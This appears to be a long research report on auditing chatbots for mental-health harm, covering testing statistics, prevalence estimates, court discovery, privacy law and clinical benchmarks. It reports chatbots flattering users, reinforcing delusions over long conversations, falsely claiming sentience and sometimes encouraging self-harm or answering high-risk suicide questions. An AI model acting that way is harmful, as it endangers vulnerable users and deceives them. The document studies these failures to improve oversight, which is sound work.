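Black-box testers can't examine the parts of a product separately either. Suppose a tester repeats Maya's despairing remark and the assistant again offers to finish her essay. The tester can see that the reply was bad, but not whether the crisis detector missed the remark or raised an alarm that nobody had connected to anything. The operator would need a different fix in each case.

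A new account also differs from one that a lonely teenager has used every night for a year. The teenager's account has stored memories, and the operator may have adjusted its settings or sent its messages to a different model. Testers can imitate some of this by using an account for weeks, but they can't see which settings a real user has.

### Programming interfaces

Many operators sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send messages and collect replies automatically. An auditor can use the API to run thousands of simulated conversations overnight, and can often choose which version of a model to test. However, the API may lack some of the app's features and protections, so its replies may be safer or less safe than the app's.

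An operator can give an invited auditor a better version of this access. The auditor might compare several versions of the model and switch the safety filters on and off to find out whether the model or the filter had failed in Maya's case. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper from the research institute AVERI, found that at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access.

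### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose an auditor runs n independent tests and the chatbot passes all of them. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of passing all n tests is (1 − p)^n. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest failure rate the auditor can't rule out is the one that makes this probability 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

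An auditor needs about 30,000 clean tests to show that a chatbot fails less than once in 10,000 conversations. A single failure raises the number to about 47,000. The Youth AI Safety Institute used more than 4,000 prompts to assess ChatGPT for Teens. Even if ChatGPT had passed them all, the results would have shown only that its failure rate was probably below 1 in 1,300.

If 1.2 million people a week each had one conversation about suicidal plans, a target of one failure in 10,000 would still allow 120 bad conversations a week.

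The tests also have to be independent and resemble the conversations the auditor wants to know about. If the auditor sends one prompt 30,000 times, the result applies only to that prompt. Running 30,000 conversations as long as Maya's, with 140 messages each, would produce 4.2 million messages to grade. Clinicians couldn't read them all, so software would have to do most of the grading, and clinicians would have to check the software.

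Finding a common fault takes far fewer tests. If a chatbot fails once in 20 conversations, 60 tests have about a 95% chance of catching it. Outside testers can therefore show that a chatbot is dangerous much more easily than they can show that it is safe.

### OpenAI's estimates

Only the operator can count what happens across all its users. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one group.

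ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts the first two percentages to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

OpenAI made the estimates by writing detailed guides to the signs of each problem, which outside clinicians helped review, and measuring how often those signs appeared in real conversations. It called the results an initial analysis and warned that they might change materially as its methods improved. It didn't publish the number of conversations it examined, the error rates of its detection system or a margin of error. It also didn't break the results down by age, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 1.2 million were children.

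Even clinicians disagree about such conversations. OpenAI's experts agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether the model's replies were desirable. Judging from a few messages whether a stranger is becoming manic is probably no easier.

The percentages are weekly, and the people they count change from week to week, so the number of users who discuss suicidal plans with ChatGPT over a year could be several times 1.2 million. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published newer rates. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million users by September 2026. If the old rates still held, about 1.35 million people would show signs of suicidal planning each week, and 630,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania.

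OpenAI said that an update had cut unsatisfactory replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%, but it didn't say how common such replies were before or after, which is more important. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. OpenAI also reported that the new model met the company's standard 91% of the time in difficult test conversations, but cautioned that error rates on those tests don't represent ordinary use. An auditor with access to the company's records should first ask how common unsatisfactory replies were in ordinary use before and after the update.

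### Donated chats, complaints and incident reports

Users can export their ChatGPT history and give it to a researcher without asking OpenAI's permission. European data protection law also entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Donated chats can cover months, which makes them useful for studying how a delusion or a dependence develops. The researcher can also interview the donor about what happened after the chat ended, which the operator usually doesn't know.

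People choose whether to donate their chats to researchers. Someone who believes a chatbot ruined their life has a strong reason to donate, while a teenager who hides their chats from their parents has a strong reason not to. Researchers therefore can't use donated chats to estimate how common a problem is. The files may also leave out whether the operator's software flagged a message or gave the user a risk score.

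Complaints have the same weakness and contain less detail. Many young users tell nobody about these chats, so few will complain. Complaints can still alert investigators to a problem that many parents report.

Public databases of AI incidents, such as the one run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), mostly collect news stories. A typical OECD entry, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Data Sharing With Meta and Google* (2026), contains an AI-generated summary of a lawsuit's allegations and a warning not to treat it as the organisation's official view. An auditor can use these databases to check for kinds of harm that the test plan leaves out. AVERI's researchers did roughly this when they compared their list of risks with 300 recent incidents in another database. But an auditor can't use the databases to calculate how often harm occurs, because they don't record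 how many conversations went well.

### Leaked documents

Leaks can show what a company decided when it didn't expect outsiders to find out. The internal rules that Reuters obtained from Meta in August 2025 ran to more than 200 pages and told staff and contractors which chatbot replies to treat as acceptable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

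Meta's rules for its chatbots showed that people at the company had considered romantic conversations with children and permitted them. Testing could not have established this. A tester could have shown that a chatbot flirted with a child, but Meta could have called it a malfunction. The rules did not show how often Meta's chatbots had such conversations or how many children were affected.

Leaks also depend on luck, and the person who leaks a document chooses what the public sees. Cox's report on ChatGPT, which also came from leaked material, revealed that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read real conversations and rate the replies, and that some of their work was meant to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. An auditor now knows that such ratings exist and can ask for them.

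### Samples of real conversations

An auditor with a random sample of chat logs could see much that other evidence doesn't show, including how people in crisis write, how the chatbot replies to them, and whether the replies get worse late in a conversation. Operators can easily draw such a sample, but outsiders can get one only if the operator agrees or a law or court requires it.

The sample has to be large because the conversations an auditor is looking for are rare. If 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, a random sample would need 100 ÷ 0.0015, or about 67,000 users, to include about 100 of them. The actual number could easily be 85 or 115, so an auditor who needed at least 100 would be wise to sample nearly 80,000. For psychosis and mania, at 0.07%, a sample would need about 143,000 users to include about 100 cases. Someone would have to go through a week of each sampled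 user's chats.

An auditor could save time by using software to pick out the worrying conversations. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the users at risk (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99% of the others (its specificity). If 0.15% of a million users are at risk, the results would be as follows.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector raises an alarm | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
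| Detector stays silent | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 alarms are correct, or about 12%. The detector makes few mistakes per person, but so many people aren't at risk that false alarms far outnumber correct ones. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in a footnote to its estimates, which compared its task to testing for a rare disease.

An operator that counted alarms would report that 1.13% of its users were at risk, more than seven times the true figure. It can correct for false alarms if it knows the detector's error rates, but small mistakes in those rates can greatly change the result. If the true specificity were 98.9% and the operator assumed 99%, its corrected estimate would be 0.26% instead of the true 0.15%. An auditor should therefore treat any published prevalence with caution until the operator also publishes its error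 rates.

The detector still greatly reduces how much an auditor has to read. To find 100 real cases, an auditor would have to review about 840 flagged users instead of 67,000 random ones. But the auditor would learn nothing from those 840 about the people the detector missed, who probably include many who only hint at suicide, as Maya did. In this example, one in 6,600 unflagged users is a missed case. The auditor would need to sample unflagged users too, and finding even a few dozen missed cases would take a sample of hundreds of thousands.

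### Internal tests and design records

Some of the best evidence is in ordinary company documents. For example, an operator has to choose how sensitive its crisis detector should be, and somebody has probably written down the options. Suppose a memo showed that a more sensitive setting would have caught remarks like Maya's, but managers rejected it because it would have interrupted too many harmless chats. An auditor who read the memo could judge whether that decision was reasonable, whereas an outsider would mistake it for an oversight.

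Regulators, courts and California's future auditors can demand such records, and an operator can show them to an auditor it invites. The records cover only what the company chose to examine, although an auditor can criticise the gaps. Companies may also pick out their most flattering results, so an auditor should rerun some of the tests.

*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit of an AI company deserves. The paper's cost estimates are very uncertain.

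| Level | Time and cost | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | API access to several versions, some internal documents and interviews | Differences between documents and practice; anything the company conceals |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings, decision records, past incidents, interviews across the company | Problems outside the auditor's samples; long-running concealment |
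| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The whole model, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The paper, published in January 2026, describes the first level as achievable at the time, the third as very difficult and the fourth as infeasible. For a chatbot's crisis protocol, the second level looks like the lowest that would be of much use, because it is the first at which the auditor can compare the written protocol with what staff did in past incidents and check that the model under test is the one the public uses.

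The levels weren't designed mainly for this problem, though. Emotional dependence, psychosis linked to AI and self-harm fall under one of the paper's four categories of risk, and the other categories cover risks such as cyberattacks and stolen models. An AI company could pass a broad audit in which the auditors paid little attention to suicidal users. At the paper's second level, auditors would also sample logs of training and testing, not users' conversations.

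### Discovery

A family that sues an operator can demand chat logs, emails and test results, and question employees under oath. State attorneys general can do the same in their own lawsuits. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 could easily coordinate their requests because they share lawyers.

These records can show what people at the company knew about one user. In the April 2026 lawsuit over an alleged stalker, the woman says OpenAI had deactivated the man's account after flagging it for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she alleges that a human safety team reviewed the account the next day. The account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and named people he was targeting. She says the company warned none of them. If she is right, the reviewers' notes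 would be among the most important documents in the case, and no outside tester could have found them.

Courts have settled more about access to large numbers of chats in a copyright lawsuit than in any case about suicide. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles, and they wanted to see how ChatGPT reproduced them. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked for 120 million logs and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with personal details removed. In October 2025, OpenAI instead proposed to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work.

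Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She found that three safeguards protected users' privacy well enough: reducing tens of billions of logs to 20 million, removing personal details, and restricting by court order how the parties could use the material. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. He found no rule requiring her to choose the least burdensome method and noted that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.

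The judges also accepted that conversations unrelated to the plaintiffs' articles were relevant, because they could bear on OpenAI's defence. By the same reasoning, if OpenAI told a jury that ChatGPT usually responds well to suicidal users, a family's lawyers could ask for a sample of conversations with such users to check that claim. A judge might still give privacy more weight when the chats are about suicide.

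If one conversation in 10,000 involved suicidal planning, the 20 million logs would contain 2,000 such conversations. But the restrictions that protect users' privacy prevent the newspapers' lawyers from sharing them with a psychiatrist who wants to study them.

Discovery depends on the company searching its own files honestly. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs and parts of its president's journal (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July the plaintiffs asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversations and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its logs and training data (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). A lawyer for the Daily News said the company had made "misrepresentations" about its ability to search (ABC News, *News outlets urge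 a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it was protecting its users (24matins, *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the request. Newspapers with large legal budgets have spent years on this dispute, and few bereaved families could afford to do the same.

### Which privacy laws apply

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects what someone tells a doctor about suicidal thoughts. The law covers health care providers, insurers and the companies that handle patients' data for them. It would probably cover a therapy chatbot that a clinic supplied to its patients, but it doesn't cover Maya's assistant, because no clinic or insurer is involved. HIPAA also lets providers share records with government agencies for audits of the health system,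 so official auditors have a clearer route to records under HIPAA, even though it is the stricter law.

Other rules fill part of the gap. The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps outside HIPAA to tell users if their data is taken or shared without permission. It could apply to Lantern, the invented therapy app, but it fits a general-purpose assistant poorly. Washington State's My Health My Data Act covers a much wider range of businesses and restricts how they collect and share information about people's health, including mental health. An operator might need Washington residents' consent to show their chats to a voluntary auditor.

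European Union law gives special protection to information about a person's mental health, so a company needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground, such as scientific research with safeguards, to use it. Constantin (2026) explains in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that the EU's highest court has also ruled that a company must tell people, when it collects their data, who will receive it, even if the recipient couldn't identify anyone. An operator that expects auditors to read chats should therefore say so before the chats begin.

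In September 2026, two American users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI over the contractors who review conversations. They allege that the company misled users about their privacy while "strangers" at other firms read millions of chats without consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). If they win, auditors who rely on OpenAI's terms of use for access to chats may lose it too, unless a law gives them a separate right to it.

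OpenAI cited users' privacy when it resisted handing over the 20 million logs. But in a separate privacy lawsuit in August 2026, it argued that a user had agreed to terms that let it disclose her prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). The two arguments can be reconciled, since people who accept a company's terms may still care who reads their chats. But an operator that pays hundreds of contractors to read conversations can't easily claim that privacy rules out a few auditors.

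Some people confide in a chatbot because they think no human will find out. If they learned that an auditor might read their messages, some would stop telling the chatbot about their suicidal thoughts, and a few might not tell anyone else.

### What removing names can and can't do

De-identification means removing or replacing details that identify a person. OpenAI has published a model for this, called Privacy Filter. It looks for eight categories of information, such as names, addresses and passwords, and can run on a company's own computers before anyone else sees the text. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open-source model that strips personal data from text* notes that it doesn't guarantee legally compliant anonymisation and has trouble with languages other than English. OpenAI recommends human review for sensitive uses. According to Constantin, OpenAI warns that the filter can miss uncommon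 identifiers and remove too little when context is limited.

Even a perfect filter of this kind would leave in the details of a person's story. If a girl writes that she is the only cellist at her school, that her father is a firefighter and that her brother died last spring, her neighbours could recognise her without her name. Conversations about mental health are full of such details. The contractors who review ChatGPT conversations can't see usernames, but they can see a summary of ChatGPT's memories of the user, which sometimes suggests where the person lives.

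Removing more detail can spoil the evidence. An auditor needs to know that a user wrote "I'm 13", which medicine she takes, and whether she came back the next night in a worse state. It is better to replace each name with a code that stays the same across conversations and to give ages and places in broad terms. This leaves more privacy risk, so the operator also has to limit who can read the result.

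### Deleted chats

People may delete chats they are ashamed of, which may be the ones an auditor most needs to see. OpenAI normally erases deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days. In May 2025, Judge Wang's order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) required the company to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to erase. The obligation to keep new logs ended that September.

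Privacy advocates want companies to keep less data. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argued in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) that a company that cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much of it. This is good advice for most conversations, but deleting data quickly also destroys evidence.

An operator could delete most chats on schedule and keep a small random sample for auditors, along with the chats its crisis detector flags. The random sample matters because the detector will miss some crises, and the record-keeping duty in Adam's Law won't preserve those chats.

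### Ways to let auditors in

Companies considering a merger can share secrets through a "clean room", a closed computer system or guarded office where a small team may study sensitive files but not take them away. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests similar arrangements for AI companies, with monitored computers, confidentiality agreements and penalties for auditors who misuse what they see. Two clinicians could read a few hundred conversations in such a room without the operator sending any chats outside. The operator must not be able to see which chats they choose, or it could prepare explanations and learn to pass the next audit.

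An auditor can count events across many chats without reading them. The auditor could write a query to find, for example, how often the assistant offered a crisis line within two messages of a suicidal remark, broken down by conversation length. The operator would run the query on its own servers and return only totals, leaving out any group so small that someone might recognise a person in it. Software for this exists. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that OpenMined's PySyft, which is meant to protect both sides' secrets during an evaluation, has been trialled with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only on small systems that the public doesn't use.

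This resembles the offer the newspapers turned down, in which OpenAI would have searched the logs itself. Data Privacy and Security Insider points out that when one side controls the search tools, the other can't check whether the results are complete. An auditor can reduce that problem by writing the query and inspecting the code that runs it. The auditor could also hold test conversations beforehand through accounts the operator doesn't know about. If the query didn't count them, either the query or the log would be incomplete.

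The two methods work best together. The query would count alarms and replies across millions of users, and the clinicians in the secure room would read a random sample of flagged and unflagged chats to measure the detector's errors. Some of those chats may be only a day old, and a clinician may find a user who seems about to die. The operator should therefore keep strict control of the key that links each code to an account, so that someone can respond.

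An operator might still refuse to share evidence, and one with bad records would benefit from refusing if there were no penalty. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a rule from financial auditing, under which auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company withholds evidence without a good reason. With this rule, an operator that wouldn't let anyone check how its chatbot answers suicidal users would fail that part of the audit.

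## Do chatbot tests predict harm to people?

Academic tests of chatbots mostly measure what a chatbot writes. Auditors also want to know whether the chatbot's users come to harm, and researchers disagree about how well test scores predict that.

Some people treat a chatbot's good replies in tests as good evidence of safety, because a chatbot that recognises a suicidal message and steers the user towards help seems plainly safer than one that doesn't. In *K-Bench*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) tested 33 language models on simulated patients and concluded that the best did well enough to support their careful use for low-risk emotional support. Others want evidence from users. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) warn that a strong score on their own test isn't evidence that a model is clinically safe.

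The sceptics have a good precedent in medicine. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. A large trial then found that patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo, even though the drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats.

Some test results are bad enough to justify objecting to a chatbot without a trial, such as when it gives a suicidal teenager instructions for suicide. A good result is harder to interpret because it predicts safety only if the chatbot replies to real users much as it did in the test, and if those replies affect what users go on to do or feel.

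### Single questions

In the simplest design, researchers send a chatbot one question and grade the answer. Ryan McBain and colleagues wrote 30 questions about suicide, ranging from national statistics to requests for dangerous details, and 13 clinicians rated how risky a direct answer to each would be. The team asked three chatbots every question 100 times each, for a total of 9,000 replies. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions, and all three chatbots declined the very-high-risk ones. According to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, chatbots in this and similar studies did worst at intermediate levels of risk.

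Those chatbots ran on models from 2024. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put the same 30 questions to five newer models in March 2026, asking each question 100 times on the public website and 100 times through the API. The models gave direct answers to the very-high-risk questions 24.8% of the time through the API and 4.6% on the websites. For the high-risk questions, the figures were 80.1% and 48.4%.

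The averages hide some reversals between the API and the website. On one very-high-risk question, Claude answered directly in all 100 API runs and in none of the website runs. ChatGPT answered the same question directly once through the API and 25 times on its website. A test through one route therefore can't replace a test through the other, even when the model, question and week are the same. This matters for the field because *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) lists seven mental health benchmarks from 2025 whose developers all tested models through the API and not as finished companion apps.

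### Therapy scenarios and simulated patients

A scenario can show whether a chatbot understands a person's situation. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) took their criteria from guidelines for human therapists. They gave models short descriptions of people with mental illnesses and asked, for example, how willing the models would be to work closely with the person described. They also presented symptoms such as delusions and suicidal thoughts in therapy settings. Models of the GPT-4o generation expressed stigma and sometimes encouraged the delusions, as did the larger and newer models of the time.

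Later models handle obvious danger better. In May 2026 the company Mpathic reported testing six models on 300 role plays about suicide. Fifty licensed clinicians designed the role plays, which were each 10 to 15 turns long. The models generally responded better to explicit risk than to less clear cases (Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026)). Mpathic's separate test on eating disorders included users who presented their symptoms as discipline or fitness.

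To test longer conversations, researchers have a second language model play the patient. The best-documented test of this kind is *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), which checks how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Its 100 personas differ in age, isolation, history and willingness to talk about suicide. Thirty are at high risk, 30 at medium, 30 at low and 10 at no risk. A language model plays each persona in two conversations of up to 30 turns. A third model then grades whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive and kept within its limits as an AI.

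Vowels and colleagues used a similar method for K-Bench, with 200 simulated patients and conversations of up to 20 turns. The patients' problems included domestic violence and substance misuse as well as suicide and self-harm. Overall scores ranged from 81 to 99 out of 100. GPT-5.5 scored highest overall, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest on the part of the test about risk. Models averaged 99.8 on clinical judgement but only 79.9 on exploring risk, which includes asking how immediate the danger is and what might protect the person. Weak models often sounded kind but didn't find out what was wrong.

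A month later, *DistressBench* (2026) reported less favourable results. Clinicians and crisis counsellors had written 718 conversations and listed what a good reply to each should contain. Across 25 leading models, replies that met every criterion for recognising the crisis still missed at least one necessary step towards help 35.3% of the time. The best model's rate was 15.9%. Most of the replies that missed a step still offered some route to help, but not the particular crisis service or safety step the clinicians had asked for.

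The two results are compatible because a model can recognise danger almost every time and still send a teenager to a general helpline when the clinicians wanted a specific one. But an operator could quote the first result while its critics quote the second, so auditors should publish their criteria with any score they report.

### How an AI judge grades a conversation

Tests of this size rely on an AI judge, a language model that grades conversations against criteria written by clinicians. In an early version of VERA-MH, the judge received all the criteria at once and returned a rating, and nobody could tell how it had reached that rating. The current judge answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, starting with the most serious faults. A yes settles the rating for that part of the test, and the developer can see what went wrong. Belli and colleagues put the cost of evaluating one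 operator's chatbot at about $220.

To measure the judge's errors, researchers have clinicians grade the same conversations. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, gave 90 simulated conversations to six clinicians, three for each conversation. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

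The clinicians' agreement with one another scored 0.77, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The main AI judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority view scored 0.81.

Correcting for chance is important because if 98 of 100 replies are acceptable, a judge that approves everything will agree with clinicians 98% of the time and miss both bad replies. K-Bench's judge matched the clinicians on 94.2% of items, but that figure isn't corrected for chance. Nearly every model does well on several of the criteria, so approving everything would also produce high agreement on those.

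An auditor should care more about the share of harmful replies that the judge catches. Bentley and colleagues tried four models as judges, and they caught between 77% and 85% of the cases that most clinicians had rated as having high potential for harm.

Errors of this size can hide real differences between chatbots that rarely fail. Suppose a judge catches 80% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 4% of acceptable ones. A chatbot that fails in 1% of conversations would have a measured failure rate of 4.8%, and one that fails in 3% would have a measured rate of 6.3%. The second chatbot fails three times as often, but its measured rate is only about a third higher.

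AI judges' errors also vary with the material. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge marked 133 messages from real chat logs as expressing violent thoughts, but two researchers who read them all upheld only 82. Comparing two AI judges is a weaker check than human review because both may make the same mistakes. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), two AI judges' scores had a correlation of 0.91, while agreement with a psychiatrist on the research team was 0.73 on a stricter measure.

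Clinicians aren't a perfect standard either. When two clinicians in Bentley's study disagreed, most often one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". All six worked for Spring Health, a mental health company that employs the study's authors, and shared training may have made them agree more than outsiders would. Spring Health also advertises its own chatbot's VERA-MH score of 82 out of 100.

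The simulated patients are probably the weaker half of these tests. Bentley's clinicians found the patients' problems mostly realistic but their way of talking only somewhat realistic, and complained that the patients repeated themselves. The researchers had told some patients to be guarded about suicidal thoughts and others to be open, but the clinicians' ratings matched those instructions only 36.5% of the time. Guarded users are the hardest for a chatbot to help, so a test that makes them talkative will overstate how well the chatbot performs. None of the patients in that study was under 18.

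Vowels and colleagues compared their simulated patients with real users of a voice chatbot and found that their language overlapped substantially. But the real users had all passed a screening that excluded people at risk, so the comparison doesn't cover how a suicidal person writes.

### A chatbot that fails over 50 turns

Suppose a tester sends a companion chatbot a single message from a man who believes that radio static contains instructions for him and who wants to stop taking his medication. The chatbot passes the test because, in 99 runs out of 100, it expresses concern, doesn't confirm the belief and suggests calling his doctor.

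Tom, an invented 24-year-old user, has the same illness. He starts by asking how radio interference works and gets a good explanation. By the 10th turn he has noticed a pattern in the static, and the chatbot compliments him on his eye for detail. By the 25th the pattern has a name, and the chatbot is helping him keep a log of it. At the 40th turn he mentions that he has slept four hours in three days. At the 48th he writes that his medication makes the signal fainter, and the chatbot offers to help him compare days with and without it.

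The last reply is dangerous, but it follows naturally from the log. A tester who read each earlier reply on its own would find little wrong with most of them.

Part of the problem is that small risks per reply add up over a long conversation. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 50 is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. If the chance per reply is 1% for the first 10 turns, 2% for the next 20 and 4% for the last 20, the chance of at least one rises to 73%. Real failures aren't independent, because a bad reply stays in the conversation and makes another more likely. They would cluster in fewer conversations, and those conversations would be worse.

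K-Bench stops at 20 turns and VERA-MH at 30, so both would have ended before Tom mentioned his sleep or his tablets.

To test much longer conversations, Moore, Mock and colleagues obtained the chat histories of 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm, and replayed excerpts to current models. At each point a model was given the real conversation so far and wrote the next reply, which an AI judge graded. Excerpts in the main test held up to 20 messages. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

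The models varied widely in this test. GPT-5.4 wrote replies with delusional content 15.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for GPT-4o. But newer or larger models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed attachment to the user or claimed a bond about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, was the least sycophantic, so an audit that tested only for sycophancy would have ranked it first, but it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5% of the cases that called for it.

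Replay also has a weakness, because the evaluated model inherits another chatbot's replies and might never have led the user to that point. Simulated patients avoid this problem because they respond to what the evaluated model writes. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) tested three models with 50 simulated patients for up to 20 rounds. The models first overstepped a safety boundary after 9.2 turns on average when the patient followed a fixed progression, and after 4.6 when the patient adapted to the model's replies.

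Some risks develop over weeks. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test that follows a simulated user through 60 separate sessions, with a mental health crisis after the 30th. The user may later claim to be fine, and the researchers check whether the chatbot accepts this without evidence of recovery.

### From the test to real conversations

Only a few researchers have compared a chatbot's replies in tests with its replies to real users. The closest attempt studied Ash, Slingshot AI's support app. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) first ran four published tests on Ash and three GPT-5 models. Two tests were too easy to distinguish the models, which all scored close to 100%. On the other two, Ash gave far fewer direct answers about suicide and far less harmful content than the GPT-5 models.

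They then randomly sampled 20,000 conversations that people had with Ash in September and December 2025. An AI judge flagged 800 for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's separate crisis detector had caught 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the rest and confirmed risk in 80 that the detector had missed. In 77 of those, the chatbot itself had offered crisis resources. The other three concerned self-harm without suicidal intent.

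A test author probably wouldn't have thought of the code one user invented, in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and the strength of the urge. The detector missed the code, but the chatbot recognised it from the user's earlier explanation and offered help.

The result is encouraging for Ash, but three failures in 20,000 is a minimum because clinicians never read the conversations that the AI judge had passed. The researchers also required the judge to flag a conversation in three of four runs for the December batch, whereas one had been enough in September. Most of the authors work for Slingshot AI. A study of one product also can't show whether chatbots with higher test scores fail less often in use. Finding out would require the same review of ten or twenty chatbots, including both good and bad ones.

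Moore and colleagues think, however, that their test in *DelusionEval*, which lacked ChatGPT's memory and hidden instructions, may understate the problem in real products. They reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, on the same donated chat histories. It produced delusional content in 50.3% of replies, compared with 86.2% in the originals. Some of that gap was inevitable, because the researchers had picked the excerpts for their bad replies.

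### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Evidence about users themselves is much scarcer. In the largest experiment, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people over four weeks and more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

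People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. The voice versions seemed to help at first, but the advantage faded among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to go with less dependence than open-ended ones.

The trial assigned voices and topics to participants at random, so it can show whether these features caused a difference. Participants chose how much time to spend with the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether time spent caused one. Heavy use may make people lonely, lonely people may use chatbots heavily, or both. The trial also can't show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot, because everyone in it had one.

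A trial of 981 people is also too small to provide much evidence about psychosis. At the weekly rate OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, fewer than one of them would be expected to show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

### Donated logs, medical records and case reports

The most detailed evidence about delusions comes from people who shared their own chats. Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected logs from 19 users who reported psychological harm, many of them through a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly from chats with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be conscious, and used an AI judge to label every message.

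More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. When either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest in a message, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average.

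Chat logs can make a mechanism of harm plausible because they show who first raised an idea and whether the next replies encouraged it. But the researchers kept only logs that showed signs of delusion, and they had no comparison group. The chatbots may have flattered thousands of other users just as much without any of them becoming ill. Romantic messages may prolong conversations, or people who are already attached may send more messages of every kind, including romantic ones.

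Medical records include a clinician's view of the patient, which chat logs lack. Moore, Anthis and colleagues cite a study by Olsen and colleagues, who searched a large set of psychiatric case notes and found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. Records can show a patient's diagnosis and whether the illness began before the chatbot use. They can't show how common the problem is, because a psychiatrist may never ask about chatbots and a patient may never bring them up. They also can't show whether all-night chats were a cause or a symptom of the illness.

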